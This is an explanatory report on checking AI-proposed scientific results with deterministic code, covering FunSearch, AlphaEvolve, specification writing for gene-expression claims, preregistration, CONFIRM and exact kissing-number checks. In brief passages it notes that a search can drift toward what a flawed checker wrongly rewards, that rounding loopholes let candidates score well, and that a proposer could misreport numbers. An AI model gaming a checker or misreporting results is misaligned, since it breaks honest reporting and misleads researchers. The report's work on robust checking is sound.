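# Checking AI-proposed scientific results with deterministic code

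## How an AI proposer and a deterministic checker work together

AI systems now propose scientific results that people used to work out themselves, such as equations fitted to measurements, signals in noisy data, geometric constructions, proofs and whole statistical analyses. Most of these systems build on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that generate text and computer code by statistical prediction. LLMs can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. One response is to have the AI system, or proposer, put forward a result and use ordinary computer code to decide whether to accept it.

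A candidate is a result that the proposer has put forward but nobody has yet checked. A deterministic check is a test in which fixed code, called the checker, always returns the same verdict for the same input. For example, the checker might multiply two numbers and compare the product with a target. Asking a second language model whether a derivation looks right is not a deterministic check, because the model may answer differently the next time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also states, citing earlier work, that the judgments of such models cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid.

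### The loop

The procedure has five steps, and the fifth applies only when the aim is to search for better and better candidates.

1. A person writes a specification, i.e. a statement of what a candidate must satisfy, and codes the checker from it.
2. The proposer offers a candidate in a format that the checker can read.
3. The checker runs on the candidate and returns a verdict.
4. The program records the verdict together with the candidate, including the failures.
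5. The score goes back to the proposer, which uses it in making the next candidate.

In this loop, a scoring function grades candidates by degree to guide the search, while an acceptance test passes or fails a finished candidate. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that shows why one can't replace the other. The task is to find a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) with 50 points, as many lines as possible, and no triangles or cycles of length four. A search can score each graph by its number of lines, minus a penalty for any triangle or four-cycle. If the penalty is mild, a graph with one triangle and several extra lines may outscore every valid graph. That does little harm while the search is still improving bad graphs, but the final graph must be valid, so the acceptance test has to require exactly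 zero triangles and four-cycles.

### Why checking can cost far less than finding

One way to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers is to divide it by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The first twenty-two primes fail before 83 divides it without remainder. Checking the proposed answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers, because two more digits require roughly ten times as many trial divisions, while the work of multiplying by the school method grows only with the square of the number of digits.

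Anyone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7), can skip the search. Multiplying the factors checks them equally well whether they came from a systematic search, a trick, a lucky guess or a language model. Pairing an AI proposer with a deterministic checker works because the check doesn't depend on how the answer was found.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, observe that many problems in the mathematical sciences are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". Their example is NP-complete optimisation problems, which include many scheduling and packing tasks. Code can measure the quality of a proposed solution in polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), but most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time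 method can solve these problems.

How much easier it is to check a candidate than to find one depends on what the candidate claims. Code can quickly check that a particular schedule needs 40 machines. But the claim that no schedule needs fewer than 40 is about every possible schedule, so evaluating one doesn't prove it. Some checks also take a lot of computation, e.g. when the candidate is a method for training a machine-learning model and the checker has to train the model to grade it. And code can't check a result that can only be tested by a laboratory experiment.

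### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Researchers had already used language models to mutate programs in an evolutionary search, for example to design simulated robots that travel as far as possible. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published with academic co-authors in December 2023, applied the same idea to open problems in mathematics. It pairs an off-the-shelf language model with an automatic evaluator. The model writes programs that construct an answer instead of writing the answer directly.

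One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists, each with *n* entries of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to all zeros. The lists are added entry by entry, with arithmetic that wraps round at 3. The problem is to find the largest cap set. The user gives FunSearch an evaluation function, a starting program (which can be trivial) and preferably a skeleton of fixed code. For cap sets, the skeleton adds lists to the collection one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities.

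In each round, FunSearch draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring high scorers, and puts them into the prompt in order of score as versions 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the header of an empty version 2, which the model fills in. Evaluators run the new program and discard it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output. Otherwise it enters the database with its score. The database holds several separate populations to keep the search from settling on a single idea. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the worse half of them and restarts each with the best program from a surviving population. The typical set-up had 15 processes sampling from the model and 150 evaluating programs.

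FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3<sup>1,600</sup>, but an ordinary laptop can check the result almost instantly. For any two lists, exactly one third list would complete a forbidden triple, so the checker goes through the 130,816 pairs and looks up whether that third list is in the set. This check doesn't show whether a cap set of 513 exists, and mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

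*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extends its predecessor's method from single functions to whole programs. The user marks the blocks of code that the models may change and supplies a function that gives each solution one or more scores. Candidates can also go through increasingly difficult tests, so that weak ones drop out before the tests that take the most computation.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
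|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | an entire file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Choice of model | small; a larger one brought no benefit | stronger models give better results |
| Scores | one | several at once |

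The rows on evaluation time and model samples are best read together. Evaluating a million samples at the full twenty minutes each would take about 330,000 CPU-hours. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend on the order of 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, so three thousand candidates would take about 300,000 compute-hours. Both totals are upper limits, and an hour on an accelerator costs far more than an hour on a CPU. Still, the comparison suggests that with fewer and better proposals, a project can now use much slower checks.

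AlphaEvolve's evaluation step can include grades from a language model, although Georgiev and colleagues define its evaluator as "a deterministic piece of code". Novikov and colleagues describe this option for properties that are hard to code, such as a program's simplicity. The system can use the grades to guide the search or discard candidates. Using them to guide the search is harmless enough, but a claim that rests on such a grade has not passed a deterministic check. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, including a method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, consist of explicit objects that separate code can test. Open-source systems with the same general design, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, soon followed.

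### Unreliable proposer, reliable result

Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs on the eight-dimensional problem found a cap set of size 512, which is a poor record for the proposer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model uses hardly any context about the problem and is best seen as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. The cap set is still valid, and anyone can verify it by checking every pair of its vectors.

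Passing the check shows that a candidate is right only if the checker is sound, meaning that it never passes a candidate that violates the specification. A checker can pass a wrong candidate (a false accept) or turn away a right one (a false reject). A false reject wastes effort and may lose a discovery, but it doesn't spread a false result. False accepts are worse than their rate suggests, because proposers produce so many candidates. If a proposer submits a million candidates, of which ten are right, and the checker passes one wrong candidate in a thousand, it will accept about 1,000 wrong results along with the ten right ones. About 99% of the accepted results will then be wrong. Running the checker again doesn't help, because a deterministic checker repeats its mistake on the same candidate every time. Feeding scores back to the proposer makes the problem worse, since the search can drift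 towards whatever the checker wrongly rewards.

Soundness is also relative to the specification. If the specification for the factoring task requires only "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", then a checker that accepts 1 × 8,051 is working correctly, even though the answer is useless. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 fixes this example, but in research the missing condition is often one that specialists never write down, and a checker cannot enforce a rule that nobody coded. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) lists significance thresholds, units, sampling assumptions and choices of definition among the rules that fields commonly leave implicit.

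It is less clear how long it takes to find such conditions. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who worked over many months to discover the hidden constraints that led it to valid solutions. Both reports can be true if writing a first evaluator takes a few hours and learning what it omits takes much longer.

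The same trouble arose in a biology case that involved no deterministic checker. According to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, the biochemist Anna Pertl asked Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, for ways to attack the cancer protein MYC. Pertl and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system's reading of the question, because it had mistaken the target, certain protein clusters, for the drug. The system then produced 108 strategies overnight and discarded 107. Weeks later Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, which the first request had left out, and the system returned no viable hypothesis.

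### Reproducibility and replication

Scientific fields use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways, so this report follows the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question and each collect their own data. Replication means carrying out such a new study.

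A result can be reproducible from the same data but fail to hold in new data. Suppose an AI system reports a correlation in a hospital's records. A second team that reruns the code on the same records should get the same coefficient, in many cases down to the last bit. A team that gathers records at another hospital may find no correlation, even if the first analysis contained no error. A deterministic check of a reported number normally tests reproducibility, because it takes the data as given. Reproducing a result doesn't show that it is correct, because, as the National Academies point out, code with an undetected error will produce the same erroneous result when rerun.

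### Verification as the bottleneck

Interest in these loops has grown with the view that hypotheses now arrive faster than anyone can verify them. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI can turn data into hypotheses rapidly while verification still relies on slow evaluation by experts, so faster generation mostly adds to the backlog of unverified hypotheses. They also argue that training on human feedback does not supply the missing verification, because human raters reward output that appears correct, their ratings cover a small part of what a model can produce, and models trained this way still make confident false statements.

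*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) traces the problem to AI making plausible science easy to produce. Papers, peer review and citation developed when this took much more effort, so plausibility served as a rough filter. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds the same problem from the first idea to the published summary, and cites evidence that AI-generated ideas deteriorate more than human ones when carried out. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) puts the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions facing policymakers and science funders.

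Google builds the proposers, and Cornelio and some of her co-authors have built systems that verify equations against theory, so they all have a stake in the answer. Independent numbers are scarce. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports on a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 researchers in the US and UK. The researchers said that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are self-reports, and hypotheses can go untested for different reasons. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, stresses that the same study found AI less helpful in the laboratory. Much of the backlog is therefore probably waiting for experiments, which no checker can run. Novikov and colleagues likewise place tasks that need manual experimentation outside AlphaEvolve's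 scope. A deterministic check can still keep candidates that fail on arithmetic or existing data out of the queue.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) raises the possibility that, if AI becomes good enough, it may verify findings faster than people can understand them, so that understanding becomes the bottleneck. The paper therefore separates verified findings, which have been checked for correctness by methods the community accepts, from understood ones, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. FunSearch gives a small example of what understanding can add. While working on a problem related to cap sets, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the winning programs and noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric constructions and raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow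 with dimension from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

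## Turning a scientific claim into a test that code can run

Biologists can debate the claim "Gene G is more active in tumours than in normal tissue", but code can't test it because it doesn't specify which tumours it covers, which tissue counts as normal, how to measure activity or how large the difference has to be. If nobody settles these points in advance, whoever writes the analysis code will settle them without saying so, and that is now often the AI that proposed the claim.

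Writing a specification takes five steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence.
2. Name the object, the data, the quantity, the comparison and the tolerance.
3. List what would make the claim false.
4. Write the acceptance test so that it fails in those cases.
5. Freeze the test before the proposer starts.

### One claim, two specifications

A biologist might restrict the claim to lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, and write, "Gene G's expression is at least twice as high in lung adenocarcinomas as in normal lung tissue." Expression is the amount of RNA that cells copy from a gene. Biologists estimate it by counting RNA fragments with a sequencing machine.

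Two public collections hold suitable data. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) has data from tumours and, for some patients, a "normal" sample. As *Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* points out, those normal samples come from tissue next to the tumour. The Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx) has data from the tissue of healthy donors. Either control gives a reasonable specification. The thresholds below are only examples.

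| Part | Paired version | Healthy-donor version |
|---|---|---|
| Object | gene G, by a permanent database identifier | the same |
| Data | a dated TCGA release, patients with both a tumour and an adjacent normal sample | all lung adenocarcinomas in that release, plus lung samples from a dated GTEx release |
| Exclusion rule | drop tumour samples with less than 60% cancer cells | the same |
| Normalisation | the default method of a named software version | the same, after one pipeline has reprocessed both collections |
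| Quantity | log2 expression in the tumour minus log2 expression in the normal sample, for each patient | median log2 expression in tumours minus the median in healthy lungs |
| Statistical test | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Wilcoxon rank-sum |
| Threshold | median difference of at least 1 (a doubling), false discovery rate below 0.05 | difference of at least 1, same rate |
| Tolerance | a reported difference must match the recomputed one to within 0.005 | the same |
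| Confounders to adjust for | sequencing batch, share of cancer cells | age, sex, smoking, share of cancer cells |

Normalisation corrects for the fact that some samples yield more RNA fragments than others. The specification has to name the software because the two most popular packages, DESeq2 and edgeR, normalise differently and use different statistical tests, as *Tool choice matters* explains. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the genes that pass. The threshold applies to the unrounded difference, since 0.996 would otherwise pass after rounding.

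The two versions can disagree because tissue beside a tumour is often not quite normal. *Challenging the control through a single-cell perspective on normal adjacent tissue* found that cells from such tissue in colorectal cancer often had expression patterns between those of healthy and tumour cells. *A tumor cell specific Zona Pellucida glycoprotein 3 RNA transcript* describes an RNA transcript whose level is already raised beside the tumour and higher still inside it.

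Suppose G's typical log2 expression is 3.0 in healthy donors' lungs, 4.6 in lung tissue beside tumours and 5.2 in tumours. If the test compares tumours with the paired tissue beside them, the difference is 0.6, about a 1.5-fold rise, and the claim fails. If it compares tumours with healthy donors' lungs, the difference is 2.2, more than a fourfold rise, and the claim passes.

The choice of control could affect the result for thousands of genes. *Integrative Metatranscriptomic Analysis Reveals Disease-specific Microbiome–host Interactions in Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma* compared the same group of mouth tumours with adjacent tissue and with healthy tissue, using a twofold threshold and a false discovery rate of 0.05. It found 5,186 genes that were more active in tumours than in adjacent tissue, and 10,400 that were more active than in healthy tissue. At least 5,214 genes would therefore pass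 a test against healthy tissue but fail one against adjacent tissue. Some of that gap may be technical, since the healthy samples produced only about a quarter as many RNA reads as the adjacent ones.

Samples from healthy donors are hard to compare with tumours because TCGA and GTEx collect, preserve and sequence tissue by different protocols. *Characterizing intergenic transcription at RNA polymerase II binding sites* describes this as a noticeable batch effect. If every tumour comes from one collection and every healthy sample from the other, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the cancer from the effect of the protocol. Reprocessing the raw data with one pipeline removes differences in software but not in how hospitals handled the tissue. However, the same paper found that switching controls left its lists of cancer markers largely similar, except in oesophageal cancer,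 so the test will often give the same result with either set of controls.

Published thresholds vary at least as much. *Identification of stromal cell proportion-related genes in the breast cancer tumor microenvironment* used GTEx controls and required more than a fourfold change with a false discovery rate below 0.05. *Pyroptosis relates to tumor microenvironment remodeling and prognosis* used TCGA data and accepted a log fold change of 0.5 (about 1.4-fold if the logarithm is base 2) with p below 0.05. A gene whose expression doubles could pass the second test but not the first.

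### Listing what would make the claim false

For step 3, it helps to ask how the test could pass while the claim was wrong. For gene G:

- A few extreme tumours could raise the average while most show no change.
- Tumour samples may contain more immune cells than normal lung, and G may be active in immune cells.
- The laboratory may have sequenced tumours and normal samples in different batches.
- The cancer patients may be older than the healthy donors, or smoke more.
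- The proposer may have tried thousands of genes and submitted the luckiest.
- The rise may occur in these patients and nowhere else.

Using the median instead of the mean limits the influence of tumours with extreme values. Comparing each patient's tumour with their own normal tissue controls for age and smoking. *Cross-Platform External Validation of a Locked 12-Gene Prognostic Panel in Lung Adenocarcinoma* used this design on 58 patients and found that 11 of its 12 genes differed between tumour and normal tissue. The exclusion rule only partly accounts for immune cells, because it limits how many non-cancer cells a sample may contain but not which kinds. Testing many genes requires a correction for multiple comparisons. To find out whether the rise occurs elsewhere, the same test has to be run on a second group of patients.

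Extreme values can also mislead the statistical test, and specialists disagree about how to handle them. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, reported that DESeq2 and edgeR produce too many false positives on large human samples, and they preferred the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Hejblum and colleagues, in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, shared the concern about the two packages but argued that Wilcoxon did no better than the alternatives when given the same data. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, found that pulling in the most extreme values before running the packages substantially reduced their false positives. A specification can record which position it follows, though it can't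 settle the dispute.

The acceptance test for the paired version is then short:

```python
def accept(gene):
    d = log2_tumour[gene] - log2_normal[gene]  # one value per patient
    return (len(d) >= 40
            and median(d) >= 1.0
            and median(d_adjusted[gene]) >= 1.0
            and adjusted_p[gene] < 0.05)
```

Here `d_adjusted` holds the same differences after a regression has removed the effects of batch and cancer-cell share, and `adjusted_p` is the p-value corrected for testing every gene on a list fixed in advance. The candidate consists only of a gene's identifier, and the checker computes every number from the data, so the proposer can't pass by misreporting one. If any input is missing, the test should reject the candidate.

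### Freezing the test

Anyone who has seen both results for gene G can pick the version that passes and defend it honestly. AI makes this easier because running another analysis takes so little effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much such choices can change a result. She tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which a number seen beforehand pulls an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. She recommends fixing the outcome, the statistical test, the exclusions and the decision rule in advance, and disclosing the pilot runs as well. Readers need to know if a researcher tried fifteen prompts before registering one, even though the researcher may have done nothing wrong.

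*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research in which a language model turns a research question into a plan with required fields. Before reading any outcome data, the system freezes the plan and computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. One example plan tests the claim that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia. It specifies the expected direction, the two cohorts, the number of comparisons, the thresholds for passing, and adjustments for age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner. Fixed scripts then run the analysis, and up to five deterministic checks decide whether the system may report the claim.

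Wei and colleagues tested this on 150 deliberately flawed claims. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of them, while the four methods they compared it with, including a single language-model judge and a panel of such judges, accepted 23–38%. In some of the flawed claims, the patients and controls came mostly from different scanning sites, much as all the tumours come from one collection in the healthy-donor version of the gene test. The other methods accepted 79–100% of these claims, and the language models did so even when given evidence of the site difference.

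The comparison favours CONFIRM because the flaws break the rules that its checks enforce. At its strictest setting, CONFIRM accepted two of 19 claims that the published literature doesn't support. It also withheld 59% of the claims that the literature does support, though most of those had failed to replicate in the second cohort.

A frozen specification can still be wrong. CONFIRM rejected the claim that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles are larger in older people, because the specification had left out the version of the image-processing software, which was correlated with age. The language model proposed two valid revisions that added the software version, and both passed, including on held-out data. A revision counts as a new test, so the original specification kept its failing verdict. Revisions may not change the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the pass marks.

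A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not when that was. To confirm the date, outsiders need a dated copy that the researchers can't alter, for example in a public registry. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how language models revise probabilities, froze and hashed its plan before the formal run but did not register it publicly. It did log its departures from the procedure. One was a trial of the analysis program on three finished configurations, which displayed some of the results before the analysis was frozen.

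### Why the search needs a separate score

A yes-or-no test gives the proposer little guidance, because nearly all early candidates fail and the result doesn't show which came closest. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in the geometry problem of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can each touch all the others. The obvious score, the number of pairs that touch, doesn't reward small improvements, because a pair that nearly touches counts no more than a pair that is far apart.

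Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous score instead. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so AlphaEvolve minimised the sum, over all pairs, of (2 − distance between the axes)². Any step towards contact lowers this sum. They report that this made the search faster and more successful. For seven cylinders, the search brought the sum down to around 10<sup>−23</sup> in two hours. They also required the contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100, which closed a loophole where nearly parallel cylinders could score well because of rounding errors.

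This score, like any computed with rounded arithmetic, cannot settle whether the cylinders touch. A sum of 10<sup>−23</sup> is not zero, so a proof has to show that an exact solution lies nearby. Other mathematicians had already proved this for seven cylinders. For eight, the search could not get the sum below 0.003, which suggested that no solution exists but could also have meant that the search was poor. Kitamura, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Mutually touching cylinders* that seven is the maximum, and two of them have formalised the upper bound in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

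The stalled search also shows how a loose tolerance produces a false accept. If the squared errors add up to 0.003, no pair's distance can be off by more than about 0.055. A test that counted any distance within 0.1 of 2 as contact would therefore have accepted eight cylinders as all touching one another, which is impossible.

### Google's three tiers

Google's advice on writing AlphaEvolve evaluators divides scoring into three tiers that run in order. The table combines Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* and *Evaluator implementation patterns*.

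| Tier | What it tests | What it returns on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | before running the program: syntax, security and policy | a huge fixed penalty and zero for performance; the later tiers don't run |
| Verification | in an isolated environment: correct behaviour and constraints | partial credit, e.g. 0.8 for passing four tests out of five |
| Evaluation | speed, memory use, accuracy on fresh data or another target | no pass mark, only a lower performance score |

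The suggested penalty for failing validation is −10,000 or −100,000 in one guide and −10<sup>12</sup> in the other. The exact figure matters little as long as no performance score can outweigh it. The harness also returns a combined score, its component scores and the error logs. Google Cloud warns against having a language model calculate the score.

The verification tier is where a builder could most easily confuse the score that guides the search with the verdict on the result. Google recommends softening even hard constraints into penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to satisfying them, because a score of 0.8 gives the search more information than a failure does. But a finished result that passes four of five tests has still failed, so the acceptance test has to enforce every hard constraint as pass or fail.

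### When the proposer writes the analysis

In the cases so far, the checker's author wrote the analysis. Often the proposer writes it instead, from plain-language instructions, and even a careful specification can then result in different code. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) studied this in particle physics, where an analysis discards collision events using a series of rules called "cuts" and then plots quantities for the events that remain.

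One system starts from a task card that lists the cuts, plots and outputs. One language model picks suitable functions from a library and another writes the program, which the system runs and repairs if it crashes. For each item on the card, a "tracer" reports which lines of code implement it and where their inputs come from. A "critique" compares the tracer's report with the card and lists mismatches for a person to read. Another module looks for ambiguous phrases in the card and offers two readings of each, ideally before the model writes any code.

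Hammad and Nojiri ran five analyses ten times each with a model of 14 billion parameters, and all 50 programs ran at the first attempt. But for one analysis, of top-quark pairs, all ten programs had at least one error. The card asked for a plot of the top quark's mass from 100 to 250 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and nine programs discarded events outside that range, keeping 1,205. The tenth kept 1,777 events but left the plot empty. Eight of the ten also measured the distance to the most energetic jet of its type instead of the closest. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, made the range error in all ten runs and the jet error in eight.

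Nine runs out of ten agreed on 1,205, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error.

Rewriting the card worked better. With the revised card, the larger model made none of these errors in ten runs. One error disappeared because the physicists had changed the specification to match the models' reading of it, turning the plotting range into a cut. The smaller model also avoided the old errors but made new ones, including a wrong limit on the muons' direction in all ten runs.

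The tracer exposed the wrong jet in all eight affected programs, but the critique flagged it in only one. Neither caught the unrequested mass cut in any of the nine programs that contained it. In another analysis, both caught a wrongly computed angle in all ten runs. A version of the ambiguity module limited to three questions per card raised 208 points, of which 47 concerned choices the card had left open. These modules help a person inspect the code, but they can't serve as the acceptance test because they are language models too.

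Fixed code could have caught the mistaken mass cut. The checker's author can add an artificial event that meets every listed requirement and has a top-quark mass of 300 GeV, then require the program to keep it. A program that treats the plotting range as a cut will discard the event and fail the test. Before the proposer starts, the checker's author can write a similar small test for each definition that someone could misread.

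### Which check suits which claim

The right kind of check depends on what the claim asserts, and some claims need more than one. For gene G, the checker has to both recompute a reported number and test whether chance or a confounder could explain it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Kind of check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed object | a cap set of 512 lists | test every required property on the object, in exact arithmetic where possible | the object exists; a better one may exist too |
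| Proof | no eight equal cylinders can all touch each other | a proof assistant checks each step | the formal statement follows from the axioms; a person must confirm that it matches the claim |
| Signal in data | a star dims at regular intervals | a frozen statistic and threshold, corrected for many attempts, on held-out data | noise of the assumed kind would rarely produce such a signal; its cause is still open |
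| Equation | a formula for a pendulum's period | compare predictions with held-out data; check units and known special cases | the formula fits within the tolerance over the range tested; other formulas may fit as well |
| Simulation | airflow over a wing | compare with known solutions, refine the grid, check conserved quantities | the code solves its equations accurately in the cases tested; the equations may still describe the world badly |
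| Reported number | a median difference of 1.3 for gene G | rerun the frozen code on the frozen data and compare within the tolerance | the number follows from that data and code; the analysis may still be the wrong one |

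## Exact checks on constructed objects and formal proofs

A constructed object is among the easiest candidates to check, because the checker can test it directly, without assumptions about data or noise. For example, the kissing number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694, but no one proved that the answer is 12 until more than two centuries later. Mathematicians know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*). In other dimensions, progress generally means finding a larger arrangement or proving a lower upper bound.

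### A test in whole numbers

Put the centre of the central sphere at the origin, and let x and y be the directions from there to the centres of two outer spheres. The outer spheres don't overlap as long as the angle between x and y is at least 60°. The cosine of that angle is ⟨x,y⟩ / (|x||y|), where ⟨x,y⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) and |x| is the length of x. Since the cosine of 60° is ½, the condition is ⟨x,y⟩ ≤ ½|x||y|. A pair whose inner product is zero or negative passes at once, because its angle is at least 90°. For the other pairs, doubling and squaring both sides gives

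4⟨x,y⟩² ≤ |x|²|y|²

This form has no square roots or divisions. If the coordinates are whole numbers, every number in the test is whole too, so the computer never has to round.

In three dimensions, the 12 vectors with two entries of ±1 and one 0, such as (1,1,0) and (0,−1,1), form 66 pairs. In 42 of them the inner product is zero or negative, so they pass. In the other 24 it is 1, and every vector has squared length 2, so the test compares 4 × 1² = 4 with 2 × 2 = 4. These pairs also pass, and because the two values are equal, their outer spheres touch each other.

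Adding (1,0,0) as a thirteenth direction makes the check fail. Its inner product with (1,1,0) is 1, so the left side is again 4, but the right side is only 1 × 2 = 2. Three other pairs also fail. This rules out a thirteenth sphere only in that position.

The ties show why exact arithmetic matters. Suppose a programmer first scales the vectors to length 1, so that each non-zero entry is ±1/√2, and compares the inner products with 0.5. In standard double-precision arithmetic, computing the entry as the square root of 0.5 gives an inner product of 0.5000000000000001, which fails. Computing it as 1 divided by the square root of 2 gives 0.4999999999999999, which passes. The verdict on a valid arrangement then depends on how someone typed the formula. The whole-number version avoids this:

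```python
from itertools import combinations

def dot(x, y):
    return sum(a * b for a, b in zip(x, y))

def accept(vectors, dim):
    for v in vectors:
        if len(v) != dim or any(type(a) is not int for a in v) or not any(v):
            return False
    for x, y in combinations(vectors, 2):
        p = dot(x, y)
        if p > 0 and 4 * p * p > dot(x, x) * dot(y, y):
            return False
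    return True
```

The first loop rejects the zero vector and any vector that has the wrong number of coordinates or entries that aren't whole numbers. The zero vector is easy to overlook, but its inner product with every vector is 0, so without this check it would pass every pair test and add one to any record. Repeated vectors need no special rule, because a vector paired with its own copy fails the pair test.

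*GigaEvo* (Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve that uses a close variant of this test. All vectors must have the same squared length r², and the squared distance between any two must be at least r². For vectors of equal length the two tests agree, because the squared distance equals 2r² − 2⟨x,y⟩. The checker also tests every pair, using Python integers, which do not overflow.

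### From 592 to 604 in dimension 11

For about 40 years, the largest known arrangement in dimension 11 had 582 spheres. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised that to 592 in a 2022 preprint, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 2025. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe EinsteinArena, a website they built where AI agents submit candidates, download each other's best solutions and discuss them. Agents on the open site reached 594, and the researchers then had agents extend that result to 604.

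In the last step to 594, an agent called KawaiiCorgi started from another agent's arrangement, in which some spheres overlapped slightly, and reduced the error from about 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−50</sup>. The arrangement was still invalid, even though no physical measurement could detect an overlap that small. The agent then found that most inner products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It replaced the approximate values with exact ones, which reduced the overlap to exactly zero.

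Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, far too few to register an overlap of 10<sup>−50</sup>. Bianchi and colleagues therefore had to revise the kissing-number checker after launch, and it now works to 80 digits. It also handles whole-number submissions exactly, which is safer because an 80-digit check could still miss an overlap of 10<sup>−90</sup>. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics*, advises treating the checking code as "immutable mathematics", because altering it alters what the experiment means. If a checker has to change, its owner should rerun it on everything the old version accepted, because the change affects earlier verdicts too.

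The whole-number test doesn't directly apply to the 604-sphere arrangement, because some of its coordinates contain √2. A checker can still be exact if it stores each number a + b√2 as the pair of fractions (a, b). Every vector in the published construction has squared length 4, so the inner product of two different vectors may not exceed 2. Most of the inner products are whole numbers. Working through the formulas gives 1 + 2√2/3 and 4√2/3 as the largest of the rest. Squaring lets the checker compare both with 2 using only whole numbers. The first is at most 2 if 2√2 ≤ 3, which becomes 8 ≤ 9, and the second is at most 2 if 4√2 ≤ 6, which becomes 32 ≤ 36.

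The 604 spheres form 182,106 pairs, which a laptop can check in seconds. Arrangements in higher dimensions can be too large for this. Yang and colleagues report one in dimension 55 with 53,301,140 spheres, which form about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> pairs and would take more than two weeks to check at a billion pairs per second. They instead prove general facts about the lattices (regular grids of points) that supply most of the vectors, and use code to check the finite conditions that remain. Confirming the result then requires following the mathematical argument as well as running the program.

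### A near miss in dimension 12

The largest known kissing arrangement in dimension 12 had 840 spheres from 1971 until 2026, when Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun found one with 841 (*Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*). They started from an 840-sphere arrangement, added a vector in a random direction and used an optimiser to push crowded pairs apart. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the largest inner product is 0.499999937751, just under the permitted maximum of 0.5.

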